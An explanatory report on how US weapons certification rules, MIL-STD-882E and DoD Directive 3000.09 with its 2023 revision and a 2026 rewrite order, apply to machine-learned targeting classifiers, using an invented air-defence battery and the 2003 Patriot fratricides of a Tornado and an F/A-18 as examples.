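# Which assumptions of weapons certification fail for machine-learned systems

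## What does certifying an automated weapon involve, and what does it take for granted?

Weapons certification is the set of tests, analyses, reviews and approvals that a weapon must pass before an armed force may field it. Armed forces learned to certify automated weapons on rule-based systems. Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, can both sort radar contacts and fire on some of them with little human input, under conditions that engineers wrote. Developers train machine-learned systems on examples instead, and how these systems behave in the field depends on what they learned from those examples. The certification process is largely the same for both kinds of system.

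The United States publishes much of its certification process, which is easiest to explain with an invented weapon. Suppose the Army wants a short-range battery to protect an airbase from drones and cruise missiles. A radar follows each object in the sky and produces a track, a running record of the object's position and speed. Software called a classifier labels each track as a missile, a drone or a friendly aircraft. The battery can fire on missiles and drones without further orders, while an operator watches a screen and can stop an engagement.

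### From requirement to fielding

The battery's sponsor first writes requirements for how far out it must detect a drone, how quickly the classifier must label it, and which air corridors the battery must never fire into. Verification checks that engineers built the system to these requirements, while validation checks that the requirements describe what the troops need. A classifier that labels every track within four seconds passes verification against a four-second requirement, but it is no use if real drones come over the treeline three seconds from the fence.

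Hazard analysis begins during design. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, governs the process. Under it, engineers list every condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury, damage or loss. For the battery, the worst entry is that the classifier labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and the battery shoots it down. This would be fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

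Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. Severity has four grades, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and a hazard that could cause a single death or a loss of $10 million is Catastrophic. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, Eliminated, is for hazards that a design change has removed. Engineers then use a matrix to combine the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic mishap rates High if it is likely to happen at some time in the life of one item, and still rates Medium if it is Improbable.

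Engineers then reduce the risk, following the standard's fixed order of preference. The first choice is to remove the hazard, which for the battery could mean removing its automatic firing mode. Next come design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, then engineered safeguards, such as an interlock that blocks a launch against any aircraft whose reply to a radio query identifies it as friendly. Warning devices rank below those, and procedures and training come last. Programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic hazards. Engineers log each hazard, each countermeasure and the evidence that it works in a tracking system that stays in use for the life of the weapon.

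*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, defines the trials that come next. Contractors and the government run developmental tests to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The government alone runs operational tests, which gauge whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which assess its survivability and lethality. The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) governs both. In developmental testing, engineers might replay recorded tracks through the classifier and then fly target drones past a prototype. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers would crew the battery while friendly jets flew overhead and testers jammed the radar. For autonomous systems, a Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing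 (2025) also recommends extensive simulation and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail. The testing envelope is the range of conditions that all these trials cover and for which the program claims its results hold.

A safety board reviews the resulting file to determine which hazards remain open and what evidence supports each countermeasure. The Navy has a standing Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board for this. The Army's equivalent decision is materiel release, the permission to hand equipment to soldiers. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, lists safety certification alongside other certifications that bear on that release. Some risk always remains, and under MIL-STD-882E an official with the right authority must accept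 it before the weapon exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the future users must formally concur.

Lawyers separately review whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or DoD Directive 3000.09, requires this legal review. It also requires senior review for some autonomous weapons, which means top Pentagon officials must approve them before development and again before fielding. The imagined battery would be exempt from senior review because it defends a staffed base against attacking objects under an operator's supervision, but it would still need the ordinary approval for fielding.

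The sequence is slow. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, although it blames unrealistic plans more than testing. There is strong pressure to shorten the sequence for weapons like the one imagined here. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November 2026 memo from the defense secretary is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

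### How much software work the standard demands

An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by counting stuck valves. MIL-STD-882E rules out that method for software. According to the standard, determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data", because most software serves one application and has no fleet of identical predecessors. The standard therefore uses an amount of work in place of the missing probability.

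Two ratings set that amount. The first is the severity of the worst mishap to which the software could contribute, and the second is the software control category, which grades how much the software controls and what could keep its errors from causing harm. A table combines the two ratings into a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Software control category | What it would mean in the battery | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
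|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software can cause a launch, and no planned intervention can prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software can cause a launch, but an independent safeguard has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A launch needs a further command, and independent back-ups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | The software informs the operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
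| 5. No safety impact | The software has no safety role | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 does not require design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these steps.

Shooting down a crewed aircraft is a catastrophic mishap, so the battery's classifier sits at index 1 whether it falls in category 1 or category 2. If the designers change the battery so that it fires only when the operator presses a button, and add independent safeguards against each hazard, the classifier moves to category 3 and index 2, and nobody has to analyse its code. The scrutiny required of the software therefore depends on how much engineers trust the operator and the safeguards.

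The index sets the minimum work required and does not measure risk. A program can continue with that work unfinished, but if a team skips index 1 tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of a High risk.

The edition in force appears to be MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. The base text dates from 11 May 2012, and the Pentagon issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says the change was meant to bring civilian harm into safety reviews, describes the other edits as minor, and lists none to the software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the current text, but a successor, MIL-STD-882F, was then still only a possibility. The Department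 of the Air Force (2026) was applying "MIL-STD-882E (C1)" in a safety supplement of 1 May 2026. The software scheme therefore appears unchanged since 2012. Its definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so it covers a trained classifier, but it offers no guidance specific to machine learning.

### A written rule and a trained classifier

One way to build the battery's classifier is as a rules-based system, which follows conditions that engineers wrote. For example, a rule might (with invented numbers) label a track a missile if its speed is above 250 metres per second, its altitude is below 500 metres and its heading is within 10 degrees of the base. A reviewer can read this rule and ask where each figure came from. Testers can fly a target at 249 and then at 251 metres per second and watch the label change. The three yes-or-no conditions allow only eight combinations,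 so testers can try them all. The rule may still be a bad one, because a friendly jet returning to base fast and low would meet all three conditions. But if the battery shot down the jet, an investigator could point to the lines of code that allowed it.

The other way is to use a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Developers collect thousands of recorded tracks or radar images, label each with the right answer, and feed them to a program. The program multiplies each input, such as speed or altitude, by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. It repeats this through several layers to produce one score for each class.

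At the start of training, the weights are random and the scores are useless. The program scores an example, a formula measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the examples, the scores mostly agree with the labels, and the developers freeze the weights. The developers have not chosen a speed limit at any point in this process. The finished classifier may contain millions of weights, and a reviewer who reads them all will generally find no line that corresponds to "below 500 metres".

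A last step converts scores into confidence scores, which look like probabilities. The usual formula raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in class *i* = e^(score *i*) ÷ (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3))

With scores of 5 for missile, 1 for drone and 0 for friendly aircraft, the confidences are about 98 percent, 2 percent and under 1 percent. The designers might let the battery act on any label with a confidence above 95 percent. But the 98 percent is calculated using the model's weights and may not match the share of such labels that are right, which testers can find only by counting. The confidences also add up to 100 percent whatever the radar has seen. If the radar picks up a flock of geese, for which the classifier has no class, the classifier will still divide 100 percent among missile, drone and friendly aircraft.

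The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation … of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2024), a manual for testers, distinguishes conventional systems, whose decision logic people code by hand, from systems that derive their logic from patterns in training data. It warns that separate training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. The manual provides for four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune the training process with the second, the "validation dataset", whose name has little to do with validation in the sense above. Developers and testers share the third, which they use to measure what the finished model can do. Only the testers have access to the fourth, which shares no examples with the others and includes some inputs unlike anything in the training data. These procedures concentrate on supervised learning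 (training on labelled examples, as in the battery). They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and generative AI until test methods for those mature.

### Six assumptions

The sequence from requirement to fielding works only if certain things are true of the weapon and of the people who test and operate it. We inferred the six assumptions below from the steps in that sequence, and they are not an official list.

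1. Engineers can write down the required behaviour and check it. Verification needs a text to compare the system with, and software work at indices 1 to 3 includes an analysis of requirements.

2. Results from the testing envelope predict results in use. The airbase will see weather, aircraft and enemy tactics that the test range never had, and whoever approves the battery treats the trials as a fair guide to them.

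3. Testers can run enough tests to bound rare failures, that is, to show that the true failure rate very probably lies below some stated figure. The software index avoids this problem for single functions, but the official who accepts the risk of the whole battery still signs for a probability level. The figure also needs a unit. The Air Force supplement of 2026 warns that a hazard probability has no meaning without an exposure period, such as hours, events or years of service.

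4. Engineers can isolate a change and retest it. After an update they run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken. A team can afford to repeat only some of them if it knows which parts of the system the change could have reached.

5. A trained operator can recognise and correct the system's errors. The control categories give credit for intervention, and how much credit a person deserves is a matter of judgment. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the Air Force test centre to which the 2026 supplement applies, safety staff put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. When a person's action is one of the main safeguards there, engineers may not rate the mishap as rarer than level C on the centre's scale.

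6. Independent testers have the access, time and staff they need. To check the battery's classifier they must get hold of the model and its data, build a test set that the developers have not seen, and finish before the fielding decision.

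## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 require, and what have its revisions changed?

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that select or attack targets with some independence from their operators. It adds duties to the ordinary sequence of requirements, trials and approvals. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, updated only organisational titles and references in May 2017, and replaced the whole text on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version still appears to be in force.

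Every version sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is operator-supervised if the operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank the candidates and steer the munition. These categories do not depend on whether the software follows written rules or learned from data.

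The directive does not ban any of these categories. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that no version defines. It also requires senior review of some autonomous weapons.

### From 2012 to 2023

The 2023 text mentions AI throughout, whereas the 2012 text never does. Several of the wording changes matter most for weapons with a learned component.

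| Subject | 2012 text, in its 2017 edition | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What tests and training achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Software changes after operational testing | A compulsory regression test | Tests by "best-available DoD means and methods" |
| Correcting AI | No provision | Tests must confirm that algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data" |
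| Monitoring in use | No provision | The armed service must watch for changes that call for new tests |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets if its link fails | No such rule |
| Targets in exempt defensive uses | Any target except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Has no exception for the legal review |

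No set of trials can ensure that a weapon will work in every battle, so "sufficient confidence" describes more accurately what testing delivers. It is also an easier standard to meet. The change is incomplete because Section 3 of the 2023 text, which governs testing, still opens with "to ensure". Neither version gives a figure for how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A team with a learned classifier must therefore look outside the directive to learn how rare its errors must be.

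The 2023 text is stricter in other places. A weapon must now keep its engagements within a geographic area as well as a timeframe, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Designers must use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, to a degree that matches the harm an error could cause. The text also cites MIL-STD-882E, which brings in the software criticality index and the work required at each level.

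An operating state is a variable that reflects the system's status, such as standby, tracking or firing, and a state transition matrix sets out which state can follow which. Under the 2012 text, the regression test after a software change had to reveal any new state and any change in the matrix. That suits a rules-based system, whose engineers can list every state. But retraining a classifier can change which aircraft it labels as missiles without changing any state or transition. The 2023 text adds "other relevant changes", which could include a change of that kind, but it no longer requires or defines a regression test. It also leaves more to the judgment of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who decides when a new state needs further trials.

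Under a new requirement, officials must verify that tests have shown a weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour before it is fielded, if it is subject to senior review. Quick correction thus counts as a safety feature. Suppose the airbase battery begins to label a new type of friendly drone as hostile. Its developers would record examples, retrain the classifier and load the new version. But Section 3 requires appropriate testing after any further change to the system, and it sets no time limit for the retraining or the retest. A program could show that it can retrain in two days and then need months to find out whether the new version is safe.

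The monitoring clause comes closest to addressing distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring that shows when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more testing. In a senior review, officials must also verify that the monitoring covers changes in "data inputs, and use". The clause implies that test results can go out of date, but it does not specify what to measure, how much change is too much, or who must take the weapon out of service in the meantime.

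Deleting the lost-communications rule was probably a less drastic change than it looks. The old rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as an armed drone flown by remote control. If the drone lost its link, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. Compliance was one of the conditions for skipping senior review. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode of operation, so it cannot use the semi-autonomous exemption. It would still go to senior review unless another exemption covered it. However, the directive no longer contains a plain design rule that an engineer could test by cutting the link and observing what the drone does.

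"Materiel" is the military term for equipment and supplies, so under the new wording exempt defensive weapons still may not select people as targets. The wording does not seem to exclude equipment with people inside, such as a crewed aircraft. In 2012 the exemptions covered supervised autonomous weapons in static defence of staffed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 text adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects, and the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Neither text bans weapons that select people as targets, but both require senior review if those weapons would apply lethal force autonomously.

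The 2023 revision changed the waiver clause in two ways. In 2012 the three reviewing officials could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review requirements in an urgent case, except for the legal review. The 2023 text joins the list of officials with "or", so one of them is apparently enough, and it drops the exception for the legal review. Dropping the exception matters less in practice than the wording suggests, because a waiver covers only the senior review requirements and a separate clause still obliges the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver also does not cover Section 3, so the testing duties still apply in urgent cases.

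### Requirements for the AI

The 2023 text separates requirements for AI from those for the rest of the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the under secretary works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the department's AI ethical principles and its 2022 Responsible AI plan.

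A requirement for the battery's launcher might be that no missile can leave the tube while the safety switch is on. A tester can check this by trying to fire with the switch on. The requirements for the classifier start from five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that the AI has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The directive leaves it to others to turn this into a testable requirement, such as "labels no more than one friendly aircraft in 100,000 as a missile, in rain, at these ranges". Section 3 requires tests that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so the tests can be only as demanding as the requirements the program has written. The glossary does not define AI, and for "robust AI" it refers the reader to the Responsible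 AI plan.

That plan is unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by GAO. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort. Its target was 76 percent completion by fiscal year 2025, and it had reached about 55 percent. In February, the division that supports the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. GAO also found that the AI office counted finished tasks but did not measure whether responsible AI was being put into practice. The article does not show which unfinished tasks bear on weapons testing, so the count alone does not prove that a given weapon lacks good requirements. But Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials told the auditors AI weapons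 and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition.

### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 text includes a flow chart that shows which weapons need senior review. A weapon skips the review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or will it be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
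- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends staffed installations or crewed platforms, against materiel targets, from attacks that are sudden or come in large numbers?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets?

Suppose the Army takes an existing Patriot-type battery that guards an airbase and replaces its hand-written identification rules with a trained classifier. The battery can fire by itself at incoming missiles and aircraft, and an operator can stop it. It skips senior review because the directive exempts such weapons when they defend staffed installations. The switch to a classifier does not change this. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms differ substantially from those that officials approved,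 but only for weapons that needed approval in the first place. If the Army used the battery in automatic mode to protect an unstaffed depot, the exemption would no longer apply.

**A munition with a learned seeker.** An operator sees a missile launcher in drone footage and launches a munition at it. Near the end of its flight, the munition switches on its seeker, the sensor and software that steer it to the target, and the seeker searches for something that matches the launchers in its training images. The directive classes homing munitions of this kind as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's field of view. The answer to the first question is yes. If the seeker locks on to a bus parked beside the launcher, that is an unintended engagement, but the weapon remains semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what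 people intend it to attack. The arrangement relies on crew procedures, which MIL-STD-882E ranks last among ways to control a hazard.

**A munition that chooses its own targets.** A commander launches a munition to circle over an area for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. No operator has selected a particular radar. Under the 2023 glossary, an operator can instead select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class or type of target, such as air-defence radars. The munition is used to attack, so no defensive exemption applies, and a video link that allowed an operator to call off the attack would make no difference. The answer to all four questions is no.

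The circling munition therefore needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. In the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the design and its planned use account for risks to non-targets, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they check what the program has demonstrated, including the monitoring regime and how quickly the weapon can be reprogrammed.

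Section 3 applies to all three weapons, whatever route they take through the acquisition system. The battery's classifier and both seekers must undergo rigorous developmental and operational tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt. The program must test later changes and provide for monitoring. The services must complete a legal review, and Pentagon guidance is supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt.

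Senior officials outside the service that wants the weapon do not have to review the battery or the operator-directed munition. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides some outside scrutiny, but only of weapons on that office's oversight list. The flow chart sorts weapons by their use and by the operator's role, which makes sense if the main worry is a machine choosing whom to attack, but it is a poor guide to how difficult the software is to certify. The two munitions could carry the same seeker with the same trained weights, and only the one that chooses its own targets would go to senior review.

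### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which orders the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, but as of early December 2026 the Pentagon appears not to have published one, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

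The memorandum does not list the clauses to change. The update must fit both a policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and a commitment to AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines a robust system as one that keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 directive requires tests of robustness only against design requirements. If the new directive adopts the memorandum's definition, programs will need another kind of evidence, because results from inside a testing envelope cannot by themselves support a claim about conditions beyond it. The memorandum also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit, for White House review, standard methods for testing national security AI.

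A yearly review would let the policy keep up with the technology, but it could also make the rules less stable for slow programs. Major programs take an average of 12 years to deliver a first capability, according to GAO, so the directive could be reviewed a dozen times before such a program fielded anything.

The speed of the rewrite drew objections within a week. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June to the defense secretary from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine. Gallego doubted that the Pentagon could analyse the risks to its own troops in the time allowed. His most distinctive argument was that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country withdraws basing or overflight rights. Gallego (2026) asked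 how the department balances rapid adoption against that danger, and whether it has assessed adversaries' interest in provoking such incidents. A learned component gives an attacker one more thing to deceive, but decoys and spoofing also work against rules-based weapons. Both the 2012 and the 2023 texts list them as causes of failure.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, also considered the deadline tight, according to Breaking Defense. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum and noted that the Pentagon had announced an update to the directive before Trump ordered one.

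Congress has mostly tried to find out what the Pentagon does under the directive. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify it of waivers, which matters because, as DefenseScoop notes, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Notification lets legislators ask questions but gives them no veto. In the summer of 2026 a Senate panel went further and approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The panel's approval did not make the rules law, and Congress had apparently not finished its annual defense bill, the usual vehicle for such rules, by early December.

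### Is the directive strong enough, and does it cover the right things?

The directive's defenders value it as a set of procedures that can change with the technology. When the Pentagon reissued it in 2023, an official said that AI was likely to play a growing role in a range of weapons and that the department saw the need to update its policy as technology matured (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Horowitz made much the same point about the 2026 update. Gallego wants to keep the existing safeguards and credits the directive with rigorous procedures for checking that weapons work as intended, can be stopped and resist manipulation. The directive's text supports much of this. Its testing requirements apply to weapons that never reach senior review, and its clauses on monitoring and retesting cover the years after fielding, when a learned component is likely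 to meet new data.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. It does not consider the directive a substitute, because senior officials may approve any autonomous weapon that passes their review, the deputy secretary may waive the review, and the directive is only a policy of the department it restrains. The events of 2026 support the last criticism, since a president could order a rewrite in 90 days without a vote in Congress. A treaty would be harder to undo, but it would not solve the testing problem. Air-defence batteries that fire only at materiel targets would probably remain legal under many proposals, and someone would still have to certify their classifiers.

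Analysts also disagree about which systems the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the AI-enabled "kill chain" should count as a weapon system in its own right, because a definition limited to the drone or missile leaves out the part where AI now matters. The kill chain here is the software that combines data from many sensors, picks targets and decides when to attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions cause trouble, because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, but wants only an update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The claim is right about protocols but too broad about AI, because the 2023 text has several clauses on AI in weapons.

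The directive may not cover software that is separate from any weapon. The 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion that the 2012 text did not contain. For example, a program might combine drone video with intercepted radio traffic and give an officer a ranked list of 50 buildings to bomb. The officer approves the list, and aircraft drop ordinary guided bombs. If the exclusion applies to the program, none of the directive's testing duties do, although an error in the ranking could destroy the wrong building, just as an error in a weapon's seeker could.

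Counting the program as a weapon system would bring it under Section 3 but would not by itself require senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and their definition already includes software that identifies and ranks potential targets while an operator makes the selection. To require that review, the Pentagon would also have to change the exemption, or decide that an officer who approves 50 buildings from a machine's list has not really selected them. A broader definition also needs a limit, because military headquarters use too much software that sorts information for the three reviewing officials to examine all of it.

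## What did the Patriot fratricides show?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. These losses show which of the six assumptions had already failed for a weapon that the Army had fielded in 1984 and upgraded several times. Patriot's software followed written rules, so the losses are not evidence against machine learning.

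A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch the screens. Software labels each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other object. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, studied Patriot crews at the Army's request after the shootdowns.

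The batteries were in the region to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, noted that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the pilot began to descend towards the base at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them.

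The software had applied its rule correctly. It classified a target as a hostile missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification query. Engineers had written very broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide. A descending Tornado that did not reply to queries met all the criteria.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder should answer. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted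 Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. A power failure might have disabled that mode too, though the inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they did not have the wider picture of the air traffic. The investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had it.

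Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different parts of the engagement. In a minute, the crew could have called the neighbouring battery or kept watching the aircraft, and the inquiry found that the software would probably have relabelled it as its path changed. In 10 seconds, they could have done little more than accept or reject the label. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired within their rules of engagement.

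US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, crew training and a return route planned without accounting for where Patriot missiles could reach. The British list is more useful for certification because a safe design has to allow for a transponder failing on any flight.

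### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before any battery fired. They put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. As soon as someone returned a launcher to ready, the software could fire at any track it had labelled as a ballistic missile.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another US Navy pilot were flying their F/A-18s back from central Iraq to an aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the same object and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. The matching reports made all three crews more confident in their mistaken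 identification.

The officer in charge at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two interceptors left the launcher and destroyed White's jet.

Hawley and Central Command disagree about what the radar had tracked. In Central Command's account, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no object. The PAC-3 interceptor, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight, detected White's jet instead of a missile. The accounts also differ on the order the battery received. The Post reports that the command post ordered a launch, but a passage of the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits Hawley's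 version better, because it describes an order, given in breach of procedure, to bring the battery "to launch status". Neither Hawley nor the Post mentions an identification query, and if the track was false, there was nothing at that position to answer one.

The operators could have called up data showing whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a CBS 11 investigation that relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that the launcher fired before they could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had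 authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the screen and did nothing. If Riggs's sources are right, Patriot crews could catch the software's errors when they had time to check and a reason to doubt it.

### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The sortie total is plausible, since UPI (2003) reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day. The Defense Science Board describes the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though it is closer to 4,600 to 1, or about 3,700 to 1 if the two mistaken engagements are counted. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so any aircraft that a Patriot hit had to be friendly. A rule against firing at aircraft would not have prevented either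 loss, because the software had labelled both targets as missiles.

The failure rate depends on the unit of exposure. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but two in 11 engagements is 18 percent, the rate that prompted the Army to commission Hawley's study. The Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, each with a chance of just under one in a million of ending in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be about two. Under MIL-STD-882E, a program that measured the hazard per observation could have rated it Improbable and still lost two aircraft in a month. A learned classifier, even an accurate one, can also raise mostly false alarms when real targets are rare.

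### What earlier tests had found

Hawley reviewed the program's records and found that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot's software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and crew training and tactics did not account for it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no test had checked whether they could. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had secured a lasting fix.

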